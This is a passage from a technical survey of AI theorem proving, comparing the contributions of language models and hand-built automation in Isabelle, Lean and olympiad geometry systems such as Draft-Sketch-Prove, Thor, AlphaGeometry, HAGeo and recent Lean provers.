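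For the last row, the researchers removed the automated provers by replacing the sketches in Codex's examples with complete Isabelle proofs. Codex then wrote complete proofs too, and Isabelle accepted or rejected them without filling any gaps. A complete proof has to justify each step, usually by calling a tactic, so Codex could still use some of Isabelle's automation by writing `auto` or `simp`.

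Without the search, in which a program tries eleven tactics in turn and then looks through the library, Codex had to name the right tactic, and any facts that tactic needed, on every line. One wrong choice made the whole attempt fail. The drop from 39.3% to 30.3%, or 22 problems, therefore measures the benefit of having a program choose the tactics. It does not measure the benefit of the tactics themselves, because Codex still used them when it scored 30.3%, and none of the conditions limited it to weak tactics.

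Jiang and colleagues call the role of the automated provers "essential", which seems too strong, since more than three-quarters of the successes remained without them. The provers did reduce the number of attempts needed, though. Over both halves of miniF2F, Codex solved 154 problems in 100 attempts without them and reached the same total in seven attempts with them.

### Thor: the model decides when to call the hammer

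An earlier system, *Thor* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2022), lets the language model decide when to call Sledgehammer. The model has 700 million parameters and writes Isabelle proofs one step at a time. Before training it, the researchers ran Sledgehammer on the proof states in their data. Wherever Sledgehammer succeeded, they replaced the human author's step with a marker for a Sledgehammer call. The model learned from this data to predict when Sledgehammer would work, and when it writes the marker during a proof, Sledgehammer runs.

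The motive was that language models were bad at choosing library facts. In the researchers' tests, 1.9% of the model's steps that cited such facts advanced the proof, compared with 28.2% of steps that cited none.

They tested Thor on miniF2F and on PISA, a set of 3,000 theorems from Isabelle's Archive of Formal Proofs:

| Prover | miniF2F test | PISA |
|---|---|---|
| Sledgehammer | 10.4% | 25.7% |
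| Language model | 24.2% | 39.0% |
| Solved by at least one of the two | 27.5% | 48.8% |
| Thor | 29.9% | 57.0% |

The third row counts a problem as solved if either program solves it alone, so Thor's lead over that row shows the benefit of using both within one proof. The lead was 8.2 percentage points on PISA but only 2.4 points, or six problems, on miniF2F. The smaller lead on miniF2F fits the view that contest problems seldom depend on finding the right library fact.

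The language model in the second row could also call `auto`, `simp` and Isabelle's other ordinary tactics. So Thor, like the last condition of *Draft, Sketch, and Prove*, isolates the hammer's contribution but doesn't separate the contribution of tactics from that of learning. Sketches made better use of the same hammer, reaching 39.3% compared with Thor's 29.9%, but Codex was a much larger model than Thor's, and the sketching system also tried the eleven tactics on every gap.

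### Later systems in Isabelle

In *ProofAug*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025) reran *Draft, Sketch, and Prove* with a newer 7-billion-parameter language model and solved 49.2% of the test problems in 100 attempts. They attribute the gain over the original result to the model, the prompts and changes in the proving environment. In the original code, Sledgehammer had stopped after about 35 seconds instead of the intended 120, apparently because of a bug. They also warn that repeating such experiments requires the same processor, because a faster one lets the automation search further, and so solve more problems, before time runs out.

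Liu and colleagues identify two opposite faults in sketches. The first is leaving gaps too wide for Sledgehammer to fill. One sketch had established that a leaves remainder 0, 1 or 2 when divided by 3, and that the remainder of a² depends only on the remainder of a. Sledgehammer still failed to conclude that a² leaves remainder 0 or 1, although a person can do so with three small calculations.

Other sketches include unnecessary steps that hinder the proof. A single call to `eval` proves that the greatest common divisor of 180 and 168 is 12. A sketch that followed the textbook argument about common divisors failed because the language model had not specified the numbers' type.

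*ProofAug* adjusts the level of detail after the model has written a complete proof. The system keeps the parts that work and turns the others into gaps. If the automation cannot close a gap, the system deletes the surrounding block and tries the larger statement instead. This raised the score to 52.5% in 100 attempts, and a mixture of prompts and settings reached 61.9%.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *HybridProver*, also make sketches out of failed proofs, but they add a second language model to work on the gaps. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on Isabelle's libraries, one to write whole proofs and one to suggest tactics. The ablation shows how much depended on combining them:

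| Version of HybridProver | Solved |
|---|---|
| Whole-proof model alone | 45.9% |
| Tactic model alone | 39.3% |
| Solved by at least one of the two | 49.6% |
| Both models, joined by sketches | 71.3% |
| The same with Sledgehammer and its added tactics | 73.8% |

Adding Sledgehammer solved about six more problems. By then the tactic model could close most of the gaps that Sledgehammer could, although it did so by calling the same Isabelle tactics. A learned model had largely replaced hand-built search in choosing tactics, but the tactics still carried out the steps.

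Hu and colleagues also report that Isabelle accepted up to 90% of the sketches while their gaps were still open, which they take as a sign that the models usually get the overall structure right. This is weak evidence, because Isabelle accepts the statement at an open gap without proof. It would accept a sketch whose lemmas were false, or one that restated the theorem as a gap.

### The revival in Lean

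Isabelle suited this approach because of its hammer, Sledgehammer. *IsaMini* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes Lean's equivalents at the time as not yet ready or stable. It introduces a simpler proof language for Isabelle, in which a model writes the outline and an improved Sledgehammer closes the steps. This setup proved 69.1% of the PISA theorems at the first attempt and 79.2% within eight attempts. Two efforts to rebuild *Draft, Sketch, and Prove* in Lean had solved at most 28% and 31% of miniF2F's test problems.

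*Reviving DSP for Advanced Theorem Proving in the Era of Reasoning Models* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2025) brought the method back in Lean without training any new model. Its system, DSP+, writes the draft with a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. A second language model writes the sketch and lists the assumptions each gap is likely to need. If a line of the sketch contains an error, the system removes the line or replaces it with a gap. A third model, BFS-Prover, then suggests tactics for the gaps inside the tree search of `aesop`.

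DSP+ solved 79.5% of the test problems with 1,024 attempts each, and 80.7% with a stronger drafting model. Pooling six combinations of models and settings brought the total to 83.6%. Human drafts no longer gave an overall advantage.

Some gaps that look trivial to a person remained hard to fill, such as proving that π > 3.1415 or that the only positive divisors of 81 are 1, 3, 9, 27 and 81. An unfilled gap can also reveal a faulty problem statement. In one AMC problem about logarithms, the sketch needed a certain logarithm to be nonzero, which the system could not prove because the formal statement allowed n = 1. When n = 1, Lean's convention for the logarithm of zero makes the equation true and the expected answer wrong. Cao and colleagues found eight faulty statements in miniF2F by examining such gaps.

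Cao and colleagues also replaced BFS-Prover, the learned model that chose tactics, with a hand-built search over a fixed list of common tactics, including `linarith`, `nlinarith`, `field_simp`, `norm_num` and `omega`. With 128 attempts per problem, the score fell from 74.2% to 47.5%. This is nearly the reverse of the 2022 ablation, in which Jiang and colleagues removed the hand-built search and let the language model choose the tactics.

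Even so, 47.5% is far above the 28% and 31% of the earlier Lean versions, which also relied on `aesop` to fill the gaps. Better outlines probably account for much of the difference, though the settings were not identical. The fixed list of tactics failed on the other 65 problems even after a language model had broken them into lemmas. The list contains `nlinarith` but no hints for it, so some of the gaps presumably needed a well-chosen hint. Others presumably needed a longer sequence of tactics than the search could find.

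## Olympiad geometry: AlphaGeometry against solvers without a neural network

Hand-built automation is stronger in geometry than in any other olympiad subject. Most of the systems in this part of the dispute use their own plane geometry solvers and formal languages instead of Lean tactics, because in 2024 describing most IMO geometry problems in Lean still required a lot of groundwork. The division of labour is also easier to see than in Lean, because a hand-built program makes every deduction and the neural network only adds points to the diagram.

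### A deduction engine and a model that adds points

*Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system. Its deduction engine starts from a problem's given facts and applies a fixed list of geometric rules until nothing new follows. Under one such rule, if angles APB and AQB are equal, then A, B, P and Q lie on one circle.

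The engine also does what contestants call angle chasing, the adding and subtracting of angles that makes up much of a typical geometry proof. It treats the direction of each line as an unknown, so an equation between two angles becomes a linear equation in four directions. Logarithms do the same for ratios, turning AB/CD = EF/GH into log AB − log CD = log EF − log GH. The engine then solves the equations by elimination and finds every new equality that follows. From a − b = b − c and d − c = a − d, for example, it concludes that b = d. `linarith` handles equations similarly, but it tries to prove a single goal instead of looking for all conclusions.

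None of this can add a point to the diagram, and many olympiad proofs need a point that the problem doesn't mention. When the engine runs out of new facts before reaching the goal, a language model with 151 million parameters proposes an extra point, and the engine starts again on the larger diagram. Trinh and colleagues regard these auxiliary points as the geometry equivalent of the exogenous arguments that OpenAI's prover supplied to `nlinarith`.

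A simple example in the AlphaGeometry paper is to prove that a triangle ABC with AB = AC has equal angles at B and C. The symbolic engine fails to prove this alone, so the language model adds D, the midpoint of BC. Triangles ABD and ACD then have three pairs of equal sides, since AB = AC, BD = DC and they share AD. The triangles are therefore congruent, so the angles at B and C are equal.

A proof of this theorem that goes back to Pappus needs no extra point. It compares the triangle ABC with its mirror image ACB. Whether a problem needs an auxiliary point therefore depends partly on the engine's rules, and the model has to learn what its engine cannot do.

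The language model learns to propose auxiliary points from the engine's own proofs. Trinh and colleagues generated random diagrams, let the engine derive whatever it could, and traced each conclusion back to the facts it used. When a proof used points that were not needed to state the conclusion, those points became examples of auxiliary constructions. The process used 100,000 CPU workers for 72 hours and produced 100 million theorems with proofs, about nine million of them with auxiliary points. The training data included no human proofs, but the hand-built engine generated every example.

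### The first results

Trinh and colleagues tested AlphaGeometry on 30 IMO problems from 2000 to 2022 that their language could express. It excludes geometric inequalities and combinatorial geometry, for example. These are the main results:

| Solver | Solved out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Geometric rules alone | 7 |
| Wu's algebraic method, as first tested | 10 |
| Full engine, with angle and ratio chasing | 14 |
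| Engine, with points suggested by GPT-4 | 15 |
| Engine, with hand-written rules for adding points | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry, trained only on proofs with auxiliary points | 21 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

Without a model, the engine solved 14 of the 25 problems that AlphaGeometry solved, or 56%. Adding the model solved 11 more, while adding hand-written rules instead solved four more. Those rules came from earlier work by Shang-Ching Chou and others, and they are quite specific. For example, if OA and OB are perpendicular and equally long, one rule extends AO beyond O by its own length. To keep the comparison fair, Trinh and colleagues ran the rules on 250 parallel workers for an hour and a half.

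The gap was much smaller on an easier collection of 231 problems, many of them from textbooks. AlphaGeometry solved 98.7% and the engine with hand-written rules solved 92.2%.

The GPT-4 row shows that a language model is not automatically useful to the engine. GPT-4 had far broader mathematical knowledge than AlphaGeometry's small model, but it had not been trained on the engine's proofs, and the engine solved only one more problem with its suggestions.

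### Wu's method

The first challenge came in April 2024 and used Wu Wen-tsün's method from the 1970s, which turns geometry into algebra. Every point gets coordinates, and the assumptions and the conclusion each become a polynomial set equal to zero. The method arranges the assumptions so that each one can eliminate a coordinate, then divides the conclusion by them in turn. If the remainder is zero, the theorem holds, except perhaps in degenerate cases, which the method identifies.

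The triangle with two equal sides makes a good test. Put B at (0, 0), C at (c, 0) and A at (x, y). The assumption AB = AC becomes 2cx − c² = 0. The angles at B and C are equal if y/x = y/(c − x), which becomes cy − 2xy = 0. These are related by

c·(cy − 2xy) = −y·(2cx − c²).

The right-hand side is zero by assumption, so cy − 2xy must be zero unless c = 0. If c = 0, B and C are the same point and there is no triangle. The identity is a certificate with a polynomial coefficient, like the one for the AMC problem with fractions, and nobody had to think of a midpoint to find it.

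In principle the method can decide all 30 problems, but the polynomials may grow too large to handle. Trinh and colleagues had given an existing implementation 48 hours per problem, and it solved ten. Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, translated the problems by hand into the format of JGEX, an older geometry program, and solved 15. They could not translate four of the 30. On a laptop, 14 of the 15 took less than five seconds each and the other took three minutes. On the other problems they translated, the laptop ran out of memory within five minutes.

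Running Wu's method alongside AlphaGeometry's deduction engine, still without a language model, solved 21 problems within five minutes each. That is between the average for bronze medallists, 19.3, and the average for silver medallists, 22.9. (Researchers get these figures by converting contestants' marks on the same problems. The average for gold medallists is 25.9, and "gold-medal level" in this literature refers to geometry only.)

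AlphaGeometry had missed two of the 15 problems that Wu's method solved, so together the two systems solved 27. The 21 therefore include 19 of AlphaGeometry's 25, and the other six were solved only with the language model's points.

Wu's method produces pages of polynomials, whereas AlphaGeometry produces a proof that a contestant could have written. A reader who wants an explanation will prefer AlphaGeometry's proof, but that doesn't affect whether automation could have proved the theorem. As Sinha and colleagues argue, unreadable proofs are a poor reason to dismiss algebraic methods.

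### HAGeo and random points

The second challenge, in December 2025, kept the deduction engine and replaced the model with a heuristic. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (Duan, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes HAGeo, a program that chooses new points that lie on a line or circle for no obvious reason.

The program finds such coincidences by calculating with coordinates. A point becomes a candidate if three lines in the diagram meet there, if it is a midpoint that lies on an existing circle, or if it is the foot of a perpendicular and also lies on a third line. HAGeo also includes some random constructions. It picks from the candidates at random for up to six rounds, runs the engine, and starts over if the proof fails.

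With up to 4,096 such attempts per problem, HAGeo solved 28 of the 30 problems on an ordinary 64-core machine. The engine alone solved 15. When Duan and colleagues added random points, it solved 25, the same as AlphaGeometry's published score.

They give AlphaGeometry a score of 24 because its proof of the first problem from 2020 contains a mistake. One step assumes without proof that three points lie on a line, and Lean's kernel would have rejected that step.

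The 30 IMO problems are too few to rank systems whose scores differ by two or three, and most are not especially hard. Duan and colleagues therefore assembled HAGeo-409, a set of 409 olympiad problems rated for difficulty by users of a Chinese mathematics platform. Their average difficulty is 3.47 on a scale of 1 to 7, compared with 2.85 for the IMO problems.

| Difficulty | Problems | AlphaGeometry | Random points, 2,048 attempts | HAGeo, 2,048 attempts | HAGeo, 8,192 attempts |
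|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 161 | 118 | 127 | 141 | 149 |
| 3–4 | 112 | 44 | 62 | 87 | 93 |
| 4–5 | 71 | 13 | 13 | 29 | 36 |
| 5–6 | 43 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| 6–7 | 22 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| All | 409 | 177 | 204 | 263 | 287 |

The comparison is not quite fair to AlphaGeometry. To run it on one machine, Duan and colleagues kept only the 16 most promising lines of construction at each stage, while the original kept 512. Trinh and colleagues had found that keeping only eight reduced the number of IMO problems AlphaGeometry solved from 25 to 21, so the smaller search probably explains part of the gap but not all of it.

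HAGeo's deduction engine also runs about 24 times as fast as AlphaGeometry's and, unlike AlphaGeometry's, can handle two differently defined points that turn out to be the same. HAGeo's lead therefore comes from both better hand-built deduction and a different way of choosing points.

### AlphaGeometry2, and the same engine with rules or a model

One reply to HAGeo is that neural systems had already done better. In February 2025, Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues reported in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* that AlphaGeometry2 solved all 30 problems. It also solved 42 of a set of 50 that covers every IMO geometry problem from 2000 to 2024, while the original AlphaGeometry had solved 27.

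The new system has a broader language, an engine more than 300 times as fast, and larger language models that search in parallel and share the facts they establish. Its engine alone solves only 15 of the 30 problems and 16 of the 50, so the added points matter a great deal, but the model's first choice of point is rarely enough. When Chervonyi and colleagues used only that first choice, the system solved two of the 26 problems that needed extra points. With 32 varied suggestions per problem it solved nine, and the rest required the full search. If most successes come from trying many points, it is less surprising that random points do well.

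Some of the added points are still unusual. The geometry problem at the 2024 IMO, which AlphaGeometry2 solved as part of Google DeepMind's entry, concerns an angle between the centre of a triangle's inscribed circle and the midpoints of two sides. Contestants would normally solve it by calculation. AlphaGeometry2 added one point E on a bisector so that AEB is a right angle, which created the similar triangles needed for the proof. It found the proof in under 30 seconds, and HAGeo later solved the same problem in under 20.

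To separate the model from the engine, one has to hold the engine fixed. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GenesisGeo*, come closest. In a 2026 revision, they ran their own engine once with a reimplementation of HAGeo's rules and once with trained models:

| Who adds the points | 30 IMO problems | 95 IMO problems | HAGeo-409 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 16 | 2 | 103 |
| HAGeo-style rules, 8,192 attempts | 26 | 59 | 270 |
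| Model trained on text | 28 | 59 | 270 |
| Model trained on text and diagrams | 29 | 63 | 278 |

The better model beat the rules on all three sets, by three, four and eight problems. Its search could also make several times as many attempts as the rules had, within the same one-hour limit, so even this small lead may not be entirely due to learning. (Zhu and colleagues left out five of the 409 problems because AlphaGeometry's language cannot express them. They measured only 112 for AlphaGeometry on the rest, far below Duan and colleagues' 177, which shows how much these scores depend on the setup.)

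They also added HAGeo-style rules to AlphaGeometry2's engine, which then solved 25 of the 30 IMO problems. The full AlphaGeometry2, with its language models and much more computing power, solved all 30.

A system with a trained model can also solve fewer problems than one that adds points at random. In August 2026, Li, Bi and colleagues presented a new engine in *Euclid-Omni* that solves 16 of the 30 problems alone, 17 with points from GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 22 with a model they trained on 100,000 artificial problems. Solving 22 is respectable with a thousandth of AlphaGeometry's training data, but HAGeo's engine had already solved 25 with random points.

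### What a later match proves about earlier credit

HAGeo proves that most of these problems can be solved without a neural network, but the model still contributed to AlphaGeometry's 2024 results. On 11 problems, the engine finished the proof only after it had stopped and the model had proposed points. Similarly, when someone finds an elementary proof of a theorem first proved with advanced methods, mathematicians revise their opinion of how hard the theorem was but still credit the first proof to its author.

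Duan and colleagues, who designed the later system, also had the benefit of hindsight. They knew that a deduction engine with a few extra points could solve at least 25 of the 30 problems, and they could see which ones remained unsolved. They also built on an engine design that Trinh and colleagues had worked out. Their rules are still useful beyond those 30 problems, since they did well on 409 others, although the same team chose those as well.

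Hindsight matters much less for the random points. Choosing constructions at random requires no lesson from AlphaGeometry, and Trinh and colleagues could probably have tried it. At the speed of AlphaGeometry's engine, Duan and colleagues' search would have needed roughly 1,500 processor cores, and AlphaGeometry had 10,000 CPU workers. The faster engine's handling of coinciding points may also have helped, so the same search might have scored below 25 in 2024. But it could easily have scored above 18, the score of the strongest baseline, which used hand-written rules. The model's contribution would then have looked smaller from the start.

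The objection about hindsight does not apply to Wu's method, which was more than 40 years old and already implemented in software. The 48-hour test had understated its performance. The April 2024 result is therefore better evidence than HAGeo's for judging how much credit AlphaGeometry deserves, even though HAGeo solved more problems.

The number of problems that AlphaGeometry solved and hand-built solvers could not has shrunk. It was 11 compared with AlphaGeometry's own engine, and six once Wu's method was included. HAGeo missed only two problems, so the number is now at most two. Six is the fairest figure for the state of the art in early 2024, though including a random baseline might have lowered it.

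These counts don't show where the ideas came from. HAGeo is programmed to follow a piece of human advice, which is to pay attention to coincidences in a diagram. AlphaGeometry's model learned which added points help, but it was trained on proofs generated by an engine that uses human-written rules.

The sixth problem of 2008 suggests that both approaches can reach the same result. A circle touches the lines through all four sides of a quadrilateral, and a diagonal cuts the quadrilateral into two triangles. The task is to show that the common outer tangents of the triangles' inscribed circles meet on the first circle. *Proposing and solving olympiad geometry with guided tree search* (2024) describes TongGeometry, another neural system that solved all 30 problems, and reports that a learned estimate of progress was instrumental for two of them, including this one. AlphaGeometry2 needed to construct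 13 extra points to solve it.

Zhu and colleagues found a proof with only two auxiliary points and present it as new. Duan and colleagues print a proof by HAGeo that uses the same two points, although the definitions look different. Both points are feet of perpendiculars, one from the circle's centre to an angle bisector at one end of the diagonal, and the other from that end of the diagonal to the line joining the centre with a neighbouring corner. A program that looks for perpendiculars and coincidences was enough to solve this problem, though people who saw only the neural systems' results might well have thought it needed learned intuition.

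### Geometry in Lean in 2026

By August 2026, geometry was no longer confined to special languages. In *MechGeo*, Shen, Guo and colleagues (2026) used a language model to help translate 43 past IMO geometry problems into Lean. Their prover proved 29 and showed that the other 14 were false as written, usually because the translation had left out a condition that human readers take for granted. One statement, for example, allowed a parallelogram to be completely flat. After experts repaired the 14 statements, the system proved them too, along with a geometry problem from the 2026 IMO.

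In MechGeo a language model plans the proof and breaks it into lemmas. A library of Lean lemmas and tactics turns suitable goals into polynomial equations, and a computer algebra program outside Lean searches for polynomials c₁, …, cₙ such that

q = c₁p₁ + … + cₙpₙ,

where the assumptions say that each p is zero and the goal says that q is. Lean then checks the identity, as it does with `linarith`'s certificates.

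The plan makes the algebra manageable. Translating one problem from 2008 all at once would have given 16 quadratic equations in 22 unknowns. The model's lemmas split this into six systems, each with three equations in ten unknowns, and two small systems.

Shen and colleagues measured the tools' contribution on 231 statements, using DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the language model. The complete system proved 73. It proved 29 without the outside algebra programs, and 19 without either those programs or the translation into polynomials. Part of that drop may come from removing tools from a workflow designed around them, since a general-purpose Lean agent with the same model and time limit proved 44.

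Shen and colleagues also kept the tools and replaced DeepSeek-V4-Pro with GPT-5.6-Sol. The number of proofs rose from 73 to 175, and the system showed that another 45 statements were false. They did not repeat the test without algebra tools on the stronger model, so it is unclear how much GPT-5.6-Sol depends on those tools.

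## Language models that write whole Lean proofs, 2025 to 2026

AI systems now write proofs hundreds of lines long, whereas OpenAI's 2022 prover became known for one-line proofs. In December 2025, Axiom Math tried its AxiomProver system on that year's Putnam Competition, the leading mathematics contest for undergraduates in the United States and Canada. According to the company's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025*, the system solved eight of the twelve problems by the end of the contest and the other four in the following days. Its proof of the first problem has 652 lines, with 23 theorems and 561 tactic calls.

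A system that states and proves 23 theorems does more than choose hints. But each of its 561 tactic calls may do some of the mathematics, and tactics have improved since 2021. Dividing the credit between the model and the tactics now requires new figures for both.

### How the provers learn

Developers usually start from a language model already trained on some mathematics and code, and train it further on existing Lean proofs. Then they have it attempt many problems and reinforce the proofs that Lean accepts. Expert iteration does this in rounds, while reinforcement learning updates the model continually.

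The training reward usually depends only on whether Lean accepts the proof, so a script that uses `nlinarith` for the whole problem gets the same reward as one that builds up the result from lemmas. Lines that contribute nothing to the proof don't lower the reward either, so training does little to discourage them.

The best-known provers differ mainly in what their developers added to this loop. *From Solvers to Research*, a survey by Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), summarises the main additions. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 got its first training proofs by splitting theorems into smaller goals. Goedel-Prover-V2 trained on synthetic data and learned to correct its own proofs. A later version of Kimina-Prover keeps learning during the test and searches for useful lemmas, and Seed-Prover revises its proofs over many rounds. These models write whole proofs, but the stronger systems seldom stop at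 a first draft. *Compile to Compress* (2026) reports that making better use of Lean's output improved Goedel-Prover-V2's performance on three benchmarks by more than 50% in relative terms.

Many of the models also reason in ordinary language while they write. Yu, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *FormalMATH* on 425 problems with the older DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, allowing 3,200 attempts per problem. Reasoning raised the score of the version without reinforcement learning from 47.0% to 50.6%, but the score was 49.2% when the model also received a solution in ordinary language.

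They illustrate the difference with the equation x³ + y⁴ = 7, which has no integer solutions. When the model reasoned on its own, it used remainders on division by 13. Cubes leave 0, 1, 5, 8 or 12 and fourth powers leave 0, 1, 3 or 9, so a cube plus a fourth power never leaves 7. Tactics then checked the cases. With the supplied solution, the model used remainders on division by 7 and failed.

This second argument cannot work, so no tactic could have completed the proof. If x = −1 and y = 1, then x³ + y⁴ = 0, which leaves the same remainder as 7 when divided by 7. Yu and colleagues, however, think the argument was correct in outline and that the script left out necessary steps.

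The model's main idea in the successful proof was to use 13 as the divisor. Since 13 is the smallest divisor that works, a program trying 2, 3, 4 and so on would have reached it on the twelfth try.

### Scores on miniF2F and PutnamBench

The survey by Jiang and colleagues gives these results for the test half of miniF2F, with the date when each first appeared:

| Prover | Date | Solved | Attempts per problem |
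|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina-Prover Preview, 72 billion parameters | April 2025 | 80.7% | 8,192 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, 671 billion | April 2025 | 88.9% | 8,192 |
| Kimina-Prover, 72 billion, with learning during the test | July 2025 | 92.2% | up to about 42,000 |
| Seed-Prover | July 2025 | 99.6% | repeated revision, no fixed number |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, 32 billion | August 2025 | 92.6% | 1,024 |
| Hilbert | September 2025 | 99.2% | varies by problem |

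Seed-Prover's score means it missed one problem out of 244. Hilbert combines Goedel-Prover-V2 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model from Google. On the problems it had to break down, Hilbert called Gemini an average of 548 times and Goedel-Prover-V2 391 times. According to the survey, the systems should not be ranked by these figures, because they used different budgets, Lean versions and editions of the problems.

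With few miniF2F problems left to solve, later work on the benchmark has mostly made provers smaller. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) reports that a 4-billion-parameter model solved 89.8% with 2,048 attempts. That is slightly more than DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved with a model over 150 times as large, although the smaller model worked from corrected problem statements.

PutnamBench is a harder test made from Putnam Competition problems. When *PutnamBench* appeared in 2024, it covered 640 theorems, and neural and symbolic provers could solve only a handful. That July, Tsoukalas (2024), one of the benchmark's creators, told the Lean community that all the methods together had solved one theorem in Lean.

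The benchmark lasted about two years before it was reported fully solved. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2025) reports that the company's system, Aleph, had solved 637 of the benchmark's then 672 problems by 22 December 2025. The previous best was 462 of 660. *Aleph prover* (2026) reports 668 solved by 6 January 2026, and the company announced on 25 August 2026 that Aleph had solved all 672. Aleph also found 28 faulty formal statements, and the benchmark's maintainers accepted its corrections.

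Aleph's proofs average 924 lines and about 18 lemmas, and range from seven to 7,598 lines. Aleph called Lean an average of 2,538 times per problem, at a cost of about $74.

General-purpose models can now do similar work without special training as provers. *MerLean-Prover* (2026) describes a program that repeatedly calls Claude Opus 4.7, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, and checks the results in Lean. The program solved all twelve Putnam problems of 2025, and the slowest took just under four hours.

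### What automation now solves without a model

In 2021, the tidy search solved 44 of miniF2F's 244 test problems by trying 17 tactics. Lean 4 has since added the `grind` tactic, which solves 79 (32.4%) on its own, according to *MINIF2F-DAFNY* (Bakšys, Zetzsche and colleagues, 2025).

They also translated the benchmark into Dafny, a language for writing programs with proofs that they are correct. Dafny turns each claim into a logical formula and passes it to an automatic solver, typically Z3. It verified 95 of the test problems without any written proof. Dafny and `grind` together solved 107 problems, including 67 that each solved on its own.

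The problems that Dafny verifies with an empty proof include the first problem of the first IMO, which asks for a proof that (21n + 4)/(14n + 3) is in lowest terms. In 2022, *Draft, Sketch, and Prove* described it as highly unlikely that automation alone could finish its system's proof of this problem.

Dafny's score calls for some caution because Bakšys and colleagues chose many of the 174 lemmas in its supporting library by looking at what proof attempts required. They also took the basic definitions as axioms, although Dafny still proved 142 of the 201 problems it solved across both halves without the definitions file. Dafny also produces no proof that a small kernel can check, so one has to trust the solver.

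In October 2026, ViaLean, a program in Lean itself, did better. It solved 122 of the 244 problems with no learned model, and Lean's kernel checked every proof (Xu 2026, *Symbolic Search Is Not Exhausted*).

ViaLean builds a map of the proof states it has visited. If two routes lead to the same state, the program reuses what it found there. It sorts possible moves by type, such as rewriting, splitting into cases or arguing by contradiction, and takes one from each type in turn, because rewriting offers many candidates and could otherwise crowd out the rest. The program also searches a few steps ahead before choosing a move, and calls Mathlib's ordinary tactics to close the goals that remain. Xu gives only the total score, so it isn't clear which of these ideas helped most.

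Half of miniF2F is more than OpenAI's trained prover solved in 2022 (36.6% in 64 attempts) and close to what some learned provers solve now. Kripner and Straka (2026) report in *NanoProof* that a small prover they trained from scratch solved 50.8% in 16 attempts.

These figures show how the share of solved problems within reach of automation has changed:

| Automation | Learned prover | Share of the prover's successes that automation could reach | Problems left for the model |
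|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy search, 2021: 44 | GPT-f, eight attempts: about 71 | 62% | about 27 |
| `grind`: 79 | Seed-Prover: 243 | 33% | about 164 |
| ViaLean, 2026: 122 | Seed-Prover: 243 | 50% | about 121 |

The third row is the closer match to the first, since both programs search through combinations of tactics. Between these rows, the share fell from 62% to 50%, even though automation now solves almost three times as many problems, because the number that needed a model more than quadrupled. ViaLean's developer also benefited from five more years of work on this benchmark and on Lean's tactics, whereas Seed-Prover's result dates from 2025.

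PutnamBench seems to have no comparable up-to-date baseline, so Aleph's success on every problem doesn't show how many of them a program like ViaLean could solve. Some of the proofs took only a few lines, which suggests that such a program could solve some of the problems, but even a short proof can contain a hint or a lemma that automation would not find.

Lean has also gained hammers, which connect it to general-purpose automatic provers. Qian, Clune and colleagues (2025) made the first such connection for Lean 4 in *Lean-auto*, and *Hammering with Vampire in Lean* (2026) adds a link to Vampire, one of the strongest of these provers. In a test on Mathlib, the Vampire hammer, `grind`, `aesop` and three other tools together proved 124,854 theorems, including 21,158 that only the Vampire hammer proved. But the researchers gave every tool the exact library facts used in the original proof.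 Finding those facts is much of the work in Mathlib, and contest problems depend less on library facts, so the result doesn't show how the tools would score on PutnamBench.

Such tests can also accidentally overstate what automation can do. In *Hint-Based SMT Proof Reconstruction* (2026), `grind` proved 1,458 theorems about lists in one set-up, but only 439 when limited to what had been available at the original proof. Library authors had marked some of the theorems for `grind` to use, so in the first set-up it proved those theorems by citing them. Xu guarded against this in ViaLean's test by blocking retrieval of the theorem to be proved.

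### FormalMATH's failed proofs

The most direct criticism of how models use tactics comes from failed proofs. Yu and colleagues assembled 5,560 Lean problems, ranging from school olympiads to undergraduate courses, and gave provers 32 attempts at each. They then took 100 failed proofs from each of five provers. A language model, o4-mini, made a first diagnosis of each failure, and human experts corrected it. A proof could have several faults. The table compares how often the fault was improper use of automation with how many problems the prover solved:

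| Prover | Failures with misused automation | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover | 78% | 13.5% |
| STP | 74% | 13.9% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, with reinforcement learning | 65% | 10.2% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, without it | 62% | 9.0% |
| Kimina-Prover, 7 billion parameters | 43% | 16.5% |

Yu and colleagues conclude that the provers rely too much on tactics such as `aesop`, `simp` and `linarith`, often replacing several steps of reasoning with one call. Kimina-Prover misused automation least and solved the most problems, which fits their view. But Goedel-Prover and STP solved more problems than either DeepSeek version despite misusing automation more.

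The percentages also cover only failed proofs. A prover that calls `nlinarith` on nearly everything will use it in most of its failures and most of its successes. Readers would need to know how often the call appears in successful proofs to judge whether the habit does harm.

One of the failed proofs concerns an inequality for positive a, b and c:

1/(a³ + b³ + abc) + 1/(b³ + c³ + abc) + 1/(c³ + a³ + abc) ≤ 1/(abc).

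The prover added the fact that abc is positive. It then tried the rule that turns p/q ≤ r/s into ps ≤ rq and called `nlinarith` with the squares of a − b, b − c and c − a. The rule needs a single fraction on each side, but the left-hand side is a sum of three, so the denominators remained.

Clearing the denominators first would not have made the problem easy. The product of the three on the left has degree nine, and a polynomial of that degree in three variables can have 55 terms. `nlinarith` would then multiply its comparisons in pairs, producing even larger expressions.

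Yu and colleagues suggest proving instead that a³ + b³ + abc ≥ abc, doing the same for the other two denominators, and adding the results. This doesn't work either, because it only shows that each fraction is at most 1/(abc), so their sum is at most 3/(abc), three times the bound needed.

A stronger lemma does the job:

a³ + b³ ≥ ab(a + b).

It holds because the difference between the two sides is (a + b)(a − b)². Adding abc gives a³ + b³ + abc ≥ ab(a + b + c), so the first fraction is at most

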